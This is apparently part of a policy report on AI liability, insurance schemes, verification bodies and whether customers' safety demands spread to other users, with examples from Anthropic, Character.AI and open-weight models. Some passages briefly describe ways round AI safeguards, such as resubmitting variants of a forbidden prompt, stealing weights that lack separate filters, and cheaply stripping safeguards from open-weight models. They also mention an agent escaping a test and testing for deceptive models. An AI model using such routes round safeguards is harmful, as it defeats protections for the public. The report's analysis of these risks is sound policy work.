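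The European Union hasn't solved this problem. It updated its product liability law in 2024 to cover software and AI, but the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. CSIS expects the updated law to make little difference this decade, because few people won cases under the old one.

The industry may learn little even from successful lawsuits. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist of AIUC (2026), argues that courts are slow and that most cases are settled by lawyers without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

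Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Suppose an AI agent causes $5m of damage in an incident that had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10bn loss. A court could add about $10m to the damages. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, but the court would need a credible estimate of the odds.

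### Nuclear insurance as a precedent

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers wouldn't cover reactors at a price utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065.

The act now provides compensation in two layers. Under limits in force since 2024, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500m of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158m for each of its reactors, in instalments of at most about $25m a year. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the second layer totals roughly $15bn. Operators owe nothing beyond these two layers, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

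A $10bn nuclear accident would therefore cost insurers $500m and the pool $9.5bn, or $100m per reactor. The victims would eventually recover all their losses, whereas those in the AI example were left $6bn short even with insurance. The nuclear victims would also have less to prove, because operators have to give up some of their usual legal defences after a major accident.

CSIS points out that AI has few of the features that make this system manageable. Reactors are in known places under one federal regulator, and an accident at one is a single event that officials can easily identify. But thousands of businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and a faulty model might harm people through all of them at once. Officials would then have to decide which harms belonged to the same accident and how much each developer and deployer should pay.

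There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. If five developers each owed $158m, their pool would total only $790m. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to promise $3bn. Anthropic could afford that. It would also be much easier to collect from five developers than from every business that uses their models.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants the law to require developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has made a similar proposal based on nuclear insurance. The government would decide how much cover a developer needs and make sure insurers can pay. Insurers would judge how safe the developer is, and would lose money if they judged badly.

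Under Weil's plan, each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for a year. The insurer would reassess the risk during that year if the developer started a major training run, released a model's weights or built a model with abilities beyond those already tested. Insurers would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by giving insurers better evidence about its models.

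Weil, like Trout, doesn't think insurers need a history of losses to cover an AI catastrophe, though the usual objection is that nobody can price the risk. Insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and they need only a price at which they are willing to provide cover. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer can't afford that price and has to slow down.

This answers the objection about price better than the one about capacity. Unlike a satellite insurer, an AI insurer doesn't know the most it can lose. OpenAI reportedly found only $300m of cover, so a law that immediately required $3bn might stop even a careful developer that was willing to pay from operating. Lawmakers could avoid this by starting with a lower minimum and raising it as insurers became willing to offer more.

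Weil accepts that the premium wouldn't reflect the most extreme risks, because those would bankrupt the insurer as well. The plan would instead require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight. Weil argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting a model from theft and monitoring agents, would also help prevent catastrophes. That seems right for an agent that escapes from a test, but less convincing for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because the insurer may get no warning from small claims before a very large one.

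### A mutual owned by developers

Dattani's article proposes that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, pay for shared safety research and have members review each other's incidents. Nuclear operators already own one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which mainly covers damage to their own plants.

Suppose five developers each promise $2bn to a shared $10bn pool for covering accidents, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a $10bn accident. An accident at one developer would cost each of the other four $2bn, so that developer's risk costs each of them an expected $10m a year. The other four would have good reason to inspect that developer, and their engineers would understand its models better than an ordinary insurer's would.

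But sharing losses can weaken a rich developer's incentives. If a developer with $131bn caused a $10bn accident, it would pay only $2bn and its rivals would pay the rest, whereas without the pool it would have to pay the full amount. The mutual could avoid this by making each member pay as much as it can before the others contribute. Weil's separate proposal for shared liability works in a similar way, since developers would share only the losses left after the one that caused the catastrophe had paid.

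Competition between the members may be a harder problem. They have reasons to keep their training methods secret, and might prefer a weak standard that all of them already meet. A careful developer might also refuse to share losses with a careless one. The best reply is that members who must pay for each other's accidents could lose money under a weak standard. The pool would have to be large for this incentive to work. A developer with revenue in the tens of billions might not hand over its secrets to avoid an expected loss of $10m a year, and the government might have to make membership compulsory.

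### A government backstop

Governments have stepped in when private insurers withdrew from other catastrophic risks. After IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, Britain helped set up Pool Re to keep buildings insurable against terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers, up to $100bn a year in total payments.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI. It would pay only after officials certified a catastrophic AI loss, and only for losses above an amount that the insurance industry had to cover itself. Insurers might then offer more coverage, because they would know their maximum loss.

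A backstop compensates victims, but it does little by itself to prevent accidents. If the government paid the last $6bn in the earlier example, taxpayers would bear that part of the loss instead of the victims, and the developer and its insurer would still have no financial reason to prevent it. Developers might even take more risks if their main fear had been public anger or demands for new laws after a disaster, because compensating the victims could reduce both.

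The government could reduce this problem by charging developers according to their risk, or by recovering the money from them afterwards. To set risk-based charges, it would need information that insurers now lack, which is one reason CSIS also wants a national database of AI incidents. Recovering the money later is simpler, but works only if the developers survive.

The backstop might not have to be permanent. In 1957 the US government promised up to $500m for each nuclear accident, on top of $60m from private insurers. Congress began replacing that promise with the operators' own pool in 1975.

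### Independent verification organisations

Private bodies could also check developers without insuring them. A government would decide what safety results it wants and license these bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify the developers that achieve them. Supporters argue that IVOs would understand AI better than a regulator does and could update their tests faster.

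The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Connecticut did pass a law this spring, creating a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but won't fully protect it from liability.

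Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best rating, and a developer could look for a lenient verifier in the same way. A liability shield would make this worse, because it would give developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

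Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has certified electrical products for more than a century although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil answers that a government would need real expertise to recognise a lenient verifier, and that the reason for using IVOs was to avoid needing that expertise. Weil adds that manufacturers want honest tests because faulty products hurt their own customers, whereas much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on other people. Fire insurers also backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years, when they would have had to pay for its mistakes.

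The two approaches could be combined by having insurers hire IVOs to examine developers. An insurer would have a reason to choose a strict IVO because it would pay for anything the IVO missed. A state could also assign IVOs to developers instead of letting developers choose. If Connecticut lets developers choose, it could at least publish how often each IVO refuses certification and whether the developers it refuses are later certified by another IVO.

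## Whether one buyer's requirements protect other users

A safety requirement in one customer's contract or insurance policy protects other people only if the developer meets it by changing something that affects them too. Changes to a model's training or to the security of its weights affect everyone who uses that model. Filters and monitoring are added around the model, so they can differ between products. Promises about a customer's data usually cover only that customer.

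| What the developer changes | Who is protected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model or the security of its weights | All users of the model, and outsiders it could harm | Training the model not to deceive people |
| Filters and monitoring | Users of products with that filter, and outsiders they could harm | Blocking requests to write malware |
| Contract terms | The customer who signed | Deleting a bank's prompts after answering them |

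### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first models in the series, share the same underlying model. Before their launch in June 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and found little of it. The company expected a similar result for Fable 5 because of the shared model. If a bank had demanded that test and Anthropic had retrained the underlying model to fix a problem, users of both products would have benefited.

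Fable 5's filters are classifiers, AI systems separate from the model that look for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detects one, an older and less capable model answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Mythos 5's first users got the same model without the cybersecurity filters, and Anthropic planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology filters but keep the cybersecurity ones. A developer can therefore give each group of customers different filters without retraining the model, so a hospital that insisted on a stricter malware filter might be the only customer to get it.

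Theft would remove this distinction because the classifiers are separate systems, so someone who stole the weights behind Fable would have the model without its filters. Good security for the weights therefore protects every customer and the public, but only if it covers every copy. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced in November that approved government security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. If an agency demanded stronger security there, a thief could still target a copy stored elsewhere.

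### Business and consumer versions of Claude

A contract term that keeps one customer's data private can make misuse harder to detect, as can the limits in GSA's March draft on looking at government data. Anthropic has long kept conversations from its consumer plans for safety purposes, but it didn't keep those of businesses with "zero data retention" agreements. In June it began to require 30 days' retention for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including for those businesses.

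Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If the developer keeps none of them, it can't find the pattern later.

Large customers then helped to change the policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers in finance, health care and other industries. The system keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Wells Fargo's security chief said, "We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy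 a month earlier, according to The Stack, so Anthropic's customers also had OpenAI as an alternative.

This is unusually direct evidence that institutional buyers can change a developer's safety practice, but these buyers wanted control over their own data. While Anthropic finished the new system, eligible customers got zero retention back on Fable 5 and 5.1, which presumably made some attacks harder to detect. The system reached public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). It lets monitoring continue, which is good for outsiders, but it gives people with consumer accounts no extra privacy. Customers have to opt in to its storage and review options, which don't change how the model behaves.

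Complaints about Fable's filters had a wider effect. Anthropic had admitted at launch that the filters would catch some harmless requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the September update cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, and some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

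Everyone who uses Fable gets the looser filters, including people who never complained. We can't tell from the 85% drop in blocks how much protection outsiders lost, if any. Suppose that 95 of every 100 blocked biology questions came from students and doctors, and the other five were dangerous. Anthropic could have removed 85 of the blocks and still stopped all five dangerous requests, or it could have let some of them through.

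### Government versions that refuse less

A developer can also give a large customer its own model. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for US national security agencies, based on feedback from those agencies. The models refuse less when handling classified material, and the company says they underwent the same safety testing as its other models.

The difference makes sense for an intelligence analyst who is allowed to read classified documents. A model that refuses to handle them would be useless for that job, while a member of the public rarely has a good reason to ask for help with a leaked file. But a developer can also make a government model stricter than the public one. If an agency paid for a model that admits uncertainty more often, for example, the public version might not change. Changes to training protect everyone who uses a model, but the developer decides how many customers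 use it.

### What green building rules did to private builders

Research on other industries gives some idea of how often one buyer's requirements spread. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features such as water efficiency and indoor air quality. The rules in the main comparison applied only to city buildings, so private developers could ignore them.

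Cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than others, and their private builders might have chosen LEED without them. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and with a similar share of Toyota Priuses among their cars, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. Between 2001 and 2008, private builders in the cities with rules registered about 2.1 more LEED projects a year than builders in the matched cities, a 30% increase by the study's estimate.

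The rules seem to have affected nearby cities too. Private registrations were about 12% higher in 80 cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, compared with their own matched group. This helps rule out the explanation that officials were simply approving green projects faster, since a city's officials don't issue permits in neighboring cities.

A second test, which followed each city before and after its rule, gave weaker evidence. The increase was statistically significant for the neighbours but not for the cities with the rules, perhaps because there were only 26 of them. Matching also can't remove every difference between cities, such as having a mayor who persuades both the council and local companies to build green.

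Simcoe and Toffel's best explanation for the effect was that the rules broke a deadlock. Builders were waiting for architects and contractors who knew the LEED standard, while architects and contractors were waiting for builders who wanted it. City projects gave the architects and contractors a reason to learn it. Cities with rules gained about nine more LEED-accredited professionals a year than their matched cities, although this result was only marginally significant. The effect was no larger in cities whose residents already cared about the environment, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED. It was also no larger in small markets with little competition, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making existing suppliers cheaper.

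An earlier study by Kenneth Corts, which Simcoe and Toffel build on, found a similar effect with fuel. After governments bought cars that could run on petrol or ethanol, local filling stations began to sell more ethanol, which private drivers could then buy.

None of this shows that the buildings were better for the environment. The LEED study counted registrations, which builders make before construction. Simcoe and Toffel cite a survey of 121 certified projects that used 25–30% less energy than comparable buildings. But the owners volunteered their data, and owners of wasteful buildings had less reason to volunteer theirs. Other observers doubted that some certified buildings saved energy at all.

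### Whether ISO certificates spread and improve conduct

Companies' purchasing can spread a standard much further than a city's can. Corbett (2006), in *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, studied a family of quality management standards that more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had adopted by the end of 2003. European companies were the first to seek certification in large numbers. Corbett used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test whether exporters elsewhere became certified because their European customers expected it, and then expected the same of their own suppliers at home. The results were consistent with this explanation. A supplier with no European customers could therefore become certified because its customer had done so.

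That resembles a flow-down clause, and it gives some reason to think a bank's demands could reach a model developer through a software company. But a small software company probably has less leverage than the exporters did, because it is rarely a large customer of OpenAI, while exporters were often large customers of their local suppliers.

A certificate can also spread without improving safety much. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those certified to ISO 9001, the main standard in the ISO 9000 family, with similar uncertified ones. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and those that did grew faster in sales, jobs and pay than the uncertified survivors. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't.

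These companies did better than uncertified ones, which suggests they did more than fill in forms. But some of their growth may have come from selling to customers who required a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification. The injury results are more relevant to AI safety because they concern harm that the standard wasn't mainly designed to prevent. The improvement in injuries was small. A developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 might likewise become better organised and win more customers while its models remained about as dangerous as before.

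### Which of these routes could work for AI

A requirement can spread because a supplier pays a fixed cost once and can then offer the same thing to every customer. Simcoe and Toffel found no evidence that suppliers became cheaper this way, but the effect should matter more for software, which costs little to copy. The argument is strongest for testing. If a government makes a developer test a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, the results apply to every product that uses the model, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the test again. But a bad result may not lead to protection for other users, because the developer could either retrain the model for everyone or add a filter only to the government's version.

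The building study best supports new expertise as the way one buyer's requirements could protect other users, and AI may have a similar deadlock. Few auditors can judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous abilities are any good, and the rest have little reason to learn while few customers ask for such audits. Developers can't easily buy an audit that hardly anyone offers. A large buyer that required one could give auditors a reason to learn and developers a reason to hire them, and the auditors could then work for other developers. But they would learn only what the buyer asked for. GSA's clause, for example, will mainly create experts in protecting government data.

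Buyers may also copy a known standard to avoid writing their own. Universities already do this with HECVAT, and a private company could borrow GSA's terms on testing new versions of a model. But the building study did not find an awareness effect, which is a reason not to expect too much from copying alone.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government buys little, adopters gain few direct benefits or the standard is already mature. AI safety standards are certainly new enough, but the other two conditions are a problem. Governments account for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair, while the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was small compared with the company's commercial sales. Owners of LEED buildings can also charge 3–5% more rent, but a company that buys a model tested for its ability to help make weapons can't charge its customers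 more for that, because the test mostly protects other people.

A standard that spreads can also do harm if it is too weak. Simcoe and Toffel point out that a sharp pass mark may lead suppliers to aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. Builders and architects had invested in LEED, so switching to another standard later would have been costly. If large buyers settled on an AI certificate that does not cover dangerous abilities, auditors and developers would invest in it and have the same reason to keep it.

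### When a developer keeps the safer version for one customer

A developer can try to limit the cost of meeting a demanding buyer's requirements by giving that buyer a separate product. Whether this saves money depends on what the buyer wants.

Suppose federal agencies provide $10m of the invented developer's $100m in revenue and require a strict new filter. The filter costs $1m to build and a tenth of a cent to run on each request. The agencies send 100 million requests a year, so filtering them costs $100,000. Other customers send 3 billion, so filtering those would cost another $3m, and some of these customers would leave because the filter blocked harmless questions. The developer will probably switch the filter on only for the agencies.

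Now suppose the agencies want a model that is less likely to deceive its users. Retraining costs $2m, and other customers either like the change or don't notice it. Keeping the old model for them would mean testing, updating and running two models, at an extra cost of perhaps $5m a year, so it is cheaper to give everyone the new one. Requirements are therefore most likely to help other users when they change the model itself without making it less useful. A demand for more refusals also changes the model, but it annoys other customers, so the developer has a reason to pay for two versions.

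This kind of separation is practical, since Anthropic already varies filters, data storage and even the model by customer. Ordinary users don't always get the weaker protection. With Fable and Mythos, the public gets stricter filters than vetted institutions do. That is sensible, because a developer knows much less about an anonymous subscriber than about a hospital's research department. But Anthropic explains the strict filters by the danger of misuse, and doesn't credit any buyer with demanding them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the next version's changes to price, data retention and safeguards as responses to customers' feedback. In the case of safeguards, that feedback led to fewer interventions.

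A buyer that wanted to protect other people could use its contract to require the developer to apply a safety practice to every product that uses the same model, and to say so publicly. This would cost the developer in the filter example at least $3m a year extra, so it would want a higher price or a larger order in return. A government might agree to those terms, but a bank probably wouldn't.

A buyer's safety requirement that names one model would not cover the developer's other models. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, applies only to "covered models" such as Fable and leaves the terms for its less capable models unchanged. That limit is reasonable because the less capable models pose less risk. But a developer could also meet a buyer's terms on its best model while selling, without the same protections, an older model that is still good enough to help with a cyberattack.

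## Developers with no regulated customers

The contract terms set by a bank or government agency can protect other people only if the developer has such a customer, directly or through a software company. Some developers sell only to businesses, such as games studios and online shops, that no regulator expects to check their suppliers. Others sell an app to the public, and publishers of open-weight models may sell nothing.

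### How much revenue comes from businesses

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Two investor estimates from before its October prospectus put the share at 80% (PitchBook, 2026) and about 85% (the investment firm InterCapital). According to more recent figures from the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 provided $26.1bn, or 74% of revenue, in the year to September 2026. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, an average of roughly $230 each.

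Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all five required the same safety practice, Anthropic's expected loss from omitting it would be about $1.1bn a year. This assumes, as in the earlier example, a 50% chance that the customers notice the omission and the loss of a quarter of their business if they do.

OpenAI started as more of a consumer business but is quickly shifting toward business customers. In August, its finance chief told shareholders that consumers had provided about 60% of its revenue early in 2026 (IT之家, *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务*, 2026, a Chinese summary of a CNBC report). By the third quarter, businesses provided more than half of its revenue of about $10bn (Blake, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, 2026). Consumers still paid OpenAI nearly $5bn that quarter.

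Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, depended on subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. Its total revenue peaked at $5.3m a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on court filings and reporting by the technology site 404 Media.

The share of a developer's revenue that comes from businesses is an upper limit on the share that comes from buyers who require a safety practice. A design studio and a hospital both count as businesses, but the hospital is much more likely to send a vendor questionnaire.

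### The adoption formula without demanding buyers

The table applies the earlier adoption formula to hypothetical developers. The first three have $100m in yearly revenue. A practice pays for itself if it costs less than the total in the last column.

| Developer | Sales at risk | Premium saved | Liability avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller to unregulated firms | $1.25m | $0.3m | $0.2m | $1.75m |
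| Consumer app | $0 | $0 | $0.2m | $0.2m |
| Consumer app whose app store requires the practice | $8m | $0 | $0.2m | $8.2m |
| Open-weight publisher with no revenue or reachable assets | $0 | $0 | About $0 | About $0 |

A developer that sells to unregulated firms still faces some pressure. One of its customers might be a marketing agency that works for a bank and has to pass on the bank's terms. The table assumes that such customers provide 10% of the developer's revenue and that the developer has the same insurance as in the earlier example.

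The consumer app has no regulated customers and no insurance. Victims could collect only $30m from it, so it is judgment-proof beyond that amount. With the same accident risk as in the earlier example, the practice saves the company only $0.2m a year, so a $3m testing programme would be a bad investment.

An app store could change this even with occasional checks, if removal would lose the developer most of its business. Suppose 80% of the app's revenue passes through a store that requires the practice, has a 10% chance of noticing that it is missing, and would then remove the app. The expected loss from skipping the practice is $8m a year. Together with the liability saving, that would justify even the $8m practice that was too expensive in the original example, where the developer got 40% of its revenue from demanding buyers.

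The result depends heavily on how long the penalty lasts and whether customers can get around it. If the store put the app back after a month, the total would fall from $8.2m to less than $0.9m. If the removal were permanent but half of the affected customers subscribed through the company's website instead, the total would be $4.2m.

For the open-weight publisher, every term is about zero, so it wouldn't lose money by skipping the practice. Its researchers may still care about safety for other reasons. Large companies such as Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, do have other sales and plenty of assets at risk, although an American victim might find it hard to collect damages from a Chinese company.

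### App stores and payment companies

App stores impose only light requirements on AI apps. Apple requires apps that carry users' content to filter objectionable material, let people report it and let them block abusive users. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. A company could comply by adding a report button and a basic filter, without testing whether its chatbot encourages self-harm or helps people write malware.

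App stores often rely on outsiders to find apps that break their rules. In April 2024 Apple removed several apps that advertised the ability to make nude images of real people, after 404 Media sent it links to them. Stores may be slower to act against a powerful company. When Grok produced sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their stores, but the apps stayed up.

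A developer can also reach its users through a website. Character.AI has one, so removal from the app stores would have made it harder for new users to find but wouldn't have shut it down.

Payment companies have had a clearer effect. Mastercard requires sites that sell adult content to document the age, identity and consent of the people shown, and to review content before publishing it. A site can't obtain an actress's consent for a fake image that a stranger made of her. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, lost its card processor over sexual content. That month it banned models made to imitate real people, and told users that payment companies it hoped to work with required the ban.

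This is good evidence that a payment company can change what an AI company allows, though new laws against such images were also pushing Civitai in that direction. The payment company's pressure was less effective at removing the models. By July 2025, 404 Media had found about 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, where users had uploaded copies. A site that loses card payments can also accept cryptocurrency, though it loses customers who don't want to use it.

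Payment companies mostly worry about fraud, illegal content and scandal. They have much less reason to ask whether a model can help make a weapon, because a later attack would be hard to connect to a particular subscription payment.

### Cloud hosts and model marketplaces

A consumer app needs computers to run its model, and the company that rents them out can set conditions. Amazon's cloud division, for example, prohibits illegal uses, incitement to violence and content that exploits children. In December 2023 a smaller cloud company, OctoML, stopped generating images for Civitai after 404 Media reported that OctoML staff had worried some of the images could count as child pornography. Civitai kept its image generator running without OctoML.

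OctoML could see what its customer was producing. A cloud company that only rents out computers usually knows much less, and its other customers would object if it started reading their data. It could ask for test results before hosting a model, but a developer could move to a host that didn't ask for them.

Model marketplaces deal more directly with the publishers of open-weight models. Hugging Face can restrict or remove a model that breaks its content rules. In 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism. People who had already downloaded the model could still use and share it. A publisher that expects a marketplace to restrict its model can also release the weights elsewhere, and Alibaba runs its own marketplace, ModelScope.

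Withdrawing a model after its release is a weak remedy for dangerous abilities. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cite an American developer's tests of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, someone with the weights could strip out the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

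The most useful safety practices for an open-weight publisher, such as testing for dangerous abilities and holding back a model that fails, therefore come before release. At that stage nobody has downloaded the model, so no user can threaten to stop using it. A marketplace could apply pressure at the right time by requiring test results before listing a model. A publisher that refused would lose some convenience and publicity, but could probably still release the model.

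### What companies want from open-weight models

The two House committees spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese models, and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as their examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere reportedly built its own model on top of one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

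The committees concluded that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen (Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026)). Airbnb reportedly preferred it to American models to save money and get faster answers, according to MeriTalk. In a July letter criticising DoorDash's use of the models, the committees' chairmen acknowledged the appeal of lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

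None of these reasons is about protecting third parties. The companies did not ignore safety. They gave the committees records of their own evaluations, and running the models in the United States makes it much less likely that customers' data will end up in China. But these measures protect the companies and their customers, as buyers' precautions often do.

The report is better evidence about these three companies than about the market as a whole. Two Republican chairmen who want American businesses to rely less on Chinese AI wrote it and chose the companies as illustrations. The companies also knew that Congress might publish their answers, which gave them a reason to present their choices as ordinary business decisions.

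### Whether a deployer's questions reach the publisher

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had never paid one. If DoorDash sent Alibaba a vendor questionnaire about Qwen, Alibaba would have no duty to answer and no payment to lose. DoorDash could run its own tests on the model, add filters or use a different model, but without a contract it could not require Alibaba to do anything.

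Companies that use a model without paying for it may still have informal contact with its developer. The House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere for any communications with the developers of their models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). If those records include questions about safety, they would show whether developers reply to users who don't pay them.

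A publisher may want users who don't pay. The committees say that China's government has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers survive heavy losses. A publisher may also hope that companies will later pay it to host the model. DoorDash's decision to drop a model could therefore matter to the publisher, but it would influence safety only if the publisher knew that safety was the reason. If a user switches to another model without explaining why, the publisher might assume that the user wanted a lower price.

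Licences could eventually provide the missing contract. Some new ones require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the publisher, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Airbnb could use such a negotiation to ask for test results or notice of serious flaws. But the publisher would be negotiating for payment, and a company that had already built its product around the model would have a weak bargaining position. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one of its Chinese models.

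A deployer's insurer has the same problem. It could charge more to cover products built on models whose publishers don't release safety tests, and if enough insurers did this, publishers that wanted American users would have a reason to test. However, insurers often can't tell which models their customers run, and the customers may not know either. The committees point out that someone can adapt an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. A company could therefore use Qwen without knowing it and mistakenly tell its insurer that it doesn't.

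Precautions that an insurer requires from the deployer, such as a filter, don't affect other copies of the model. The committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even a perfect review of all the banks' suppliers would not have affected the attacker's choice of model.

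Banning such models from some uses wouldn't necessarily make them safer either. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Like GSA's foreign-control terms, a ban would mostly lead contractors to choose other models, and the publisher would lose little.

### Investors

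A company that loses money may depend more on its investors than on its customers. By August 2026 Character.AI was losing $8–9m a month. At that rate it would have needed about $100m a year in new funding, well above its peak annualised revenue of $64m. An investor supplying that money could make a safety practice a condition of further funding.

No general rule requires investors to press a developer to adopt a safety practice, and they would have a financial reason to do so only if the practice protected the value of their shares. They might worry about lawsuits from users' families, for example, but not about harm that nobody could trace to the company. The best-known case of investors intervening at an AI developer concerned who ran the company rather than what precautions it took. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.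 Investors joined most of the staff in pressing for his return, which came within five days.

A developer can also limit what investors can demand. Anthropic's prospectus says that a company organised by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors. This makes it harder for shareholders to force Anthropic to change its safety spending in either direction. A developer without such protection can look for investors who make no demands about safety, and the Chinese government wants the models of some Chinese developers to be widely used.

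### Lawsuits and safety changes at Character.AI

Character.AI is a useful test of what happens to a consumer company under heavy pressure from people who aren't its customers. Former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and two years later investors valued it at $1bn. Several families then sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

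In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It first limited them to two hours a day, and it introduced an age-checking system. Fortune (2025) reports that the company cited regulators' inquiries as part of the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also points to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits.

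No court had ordered the change, which JD Supra's *Social Links* calls a "partial ban" because teenagers could still create characters and read their old chats. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the app lacked effective age checks for children under 13, parental controls and adequate content filters. Later in 2026 the company announced better help for users who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations.

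The table separates the possible causes of these changes.

| Source of pressure | Evidence that it changed the app |
|---|---|
| Regulators and lawmakers | Strong: the company cited regulators' inquiries |
| Lawsuits | Fairly strong: the ban followed several, and legal costs were rising |
| Publicity | Plausible, but hard to separate from the lawsuits that generated it |
| App stores | No known role |
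| Institutional buyers | No known role, and little revenue at stake |
| Insurers | No known role |

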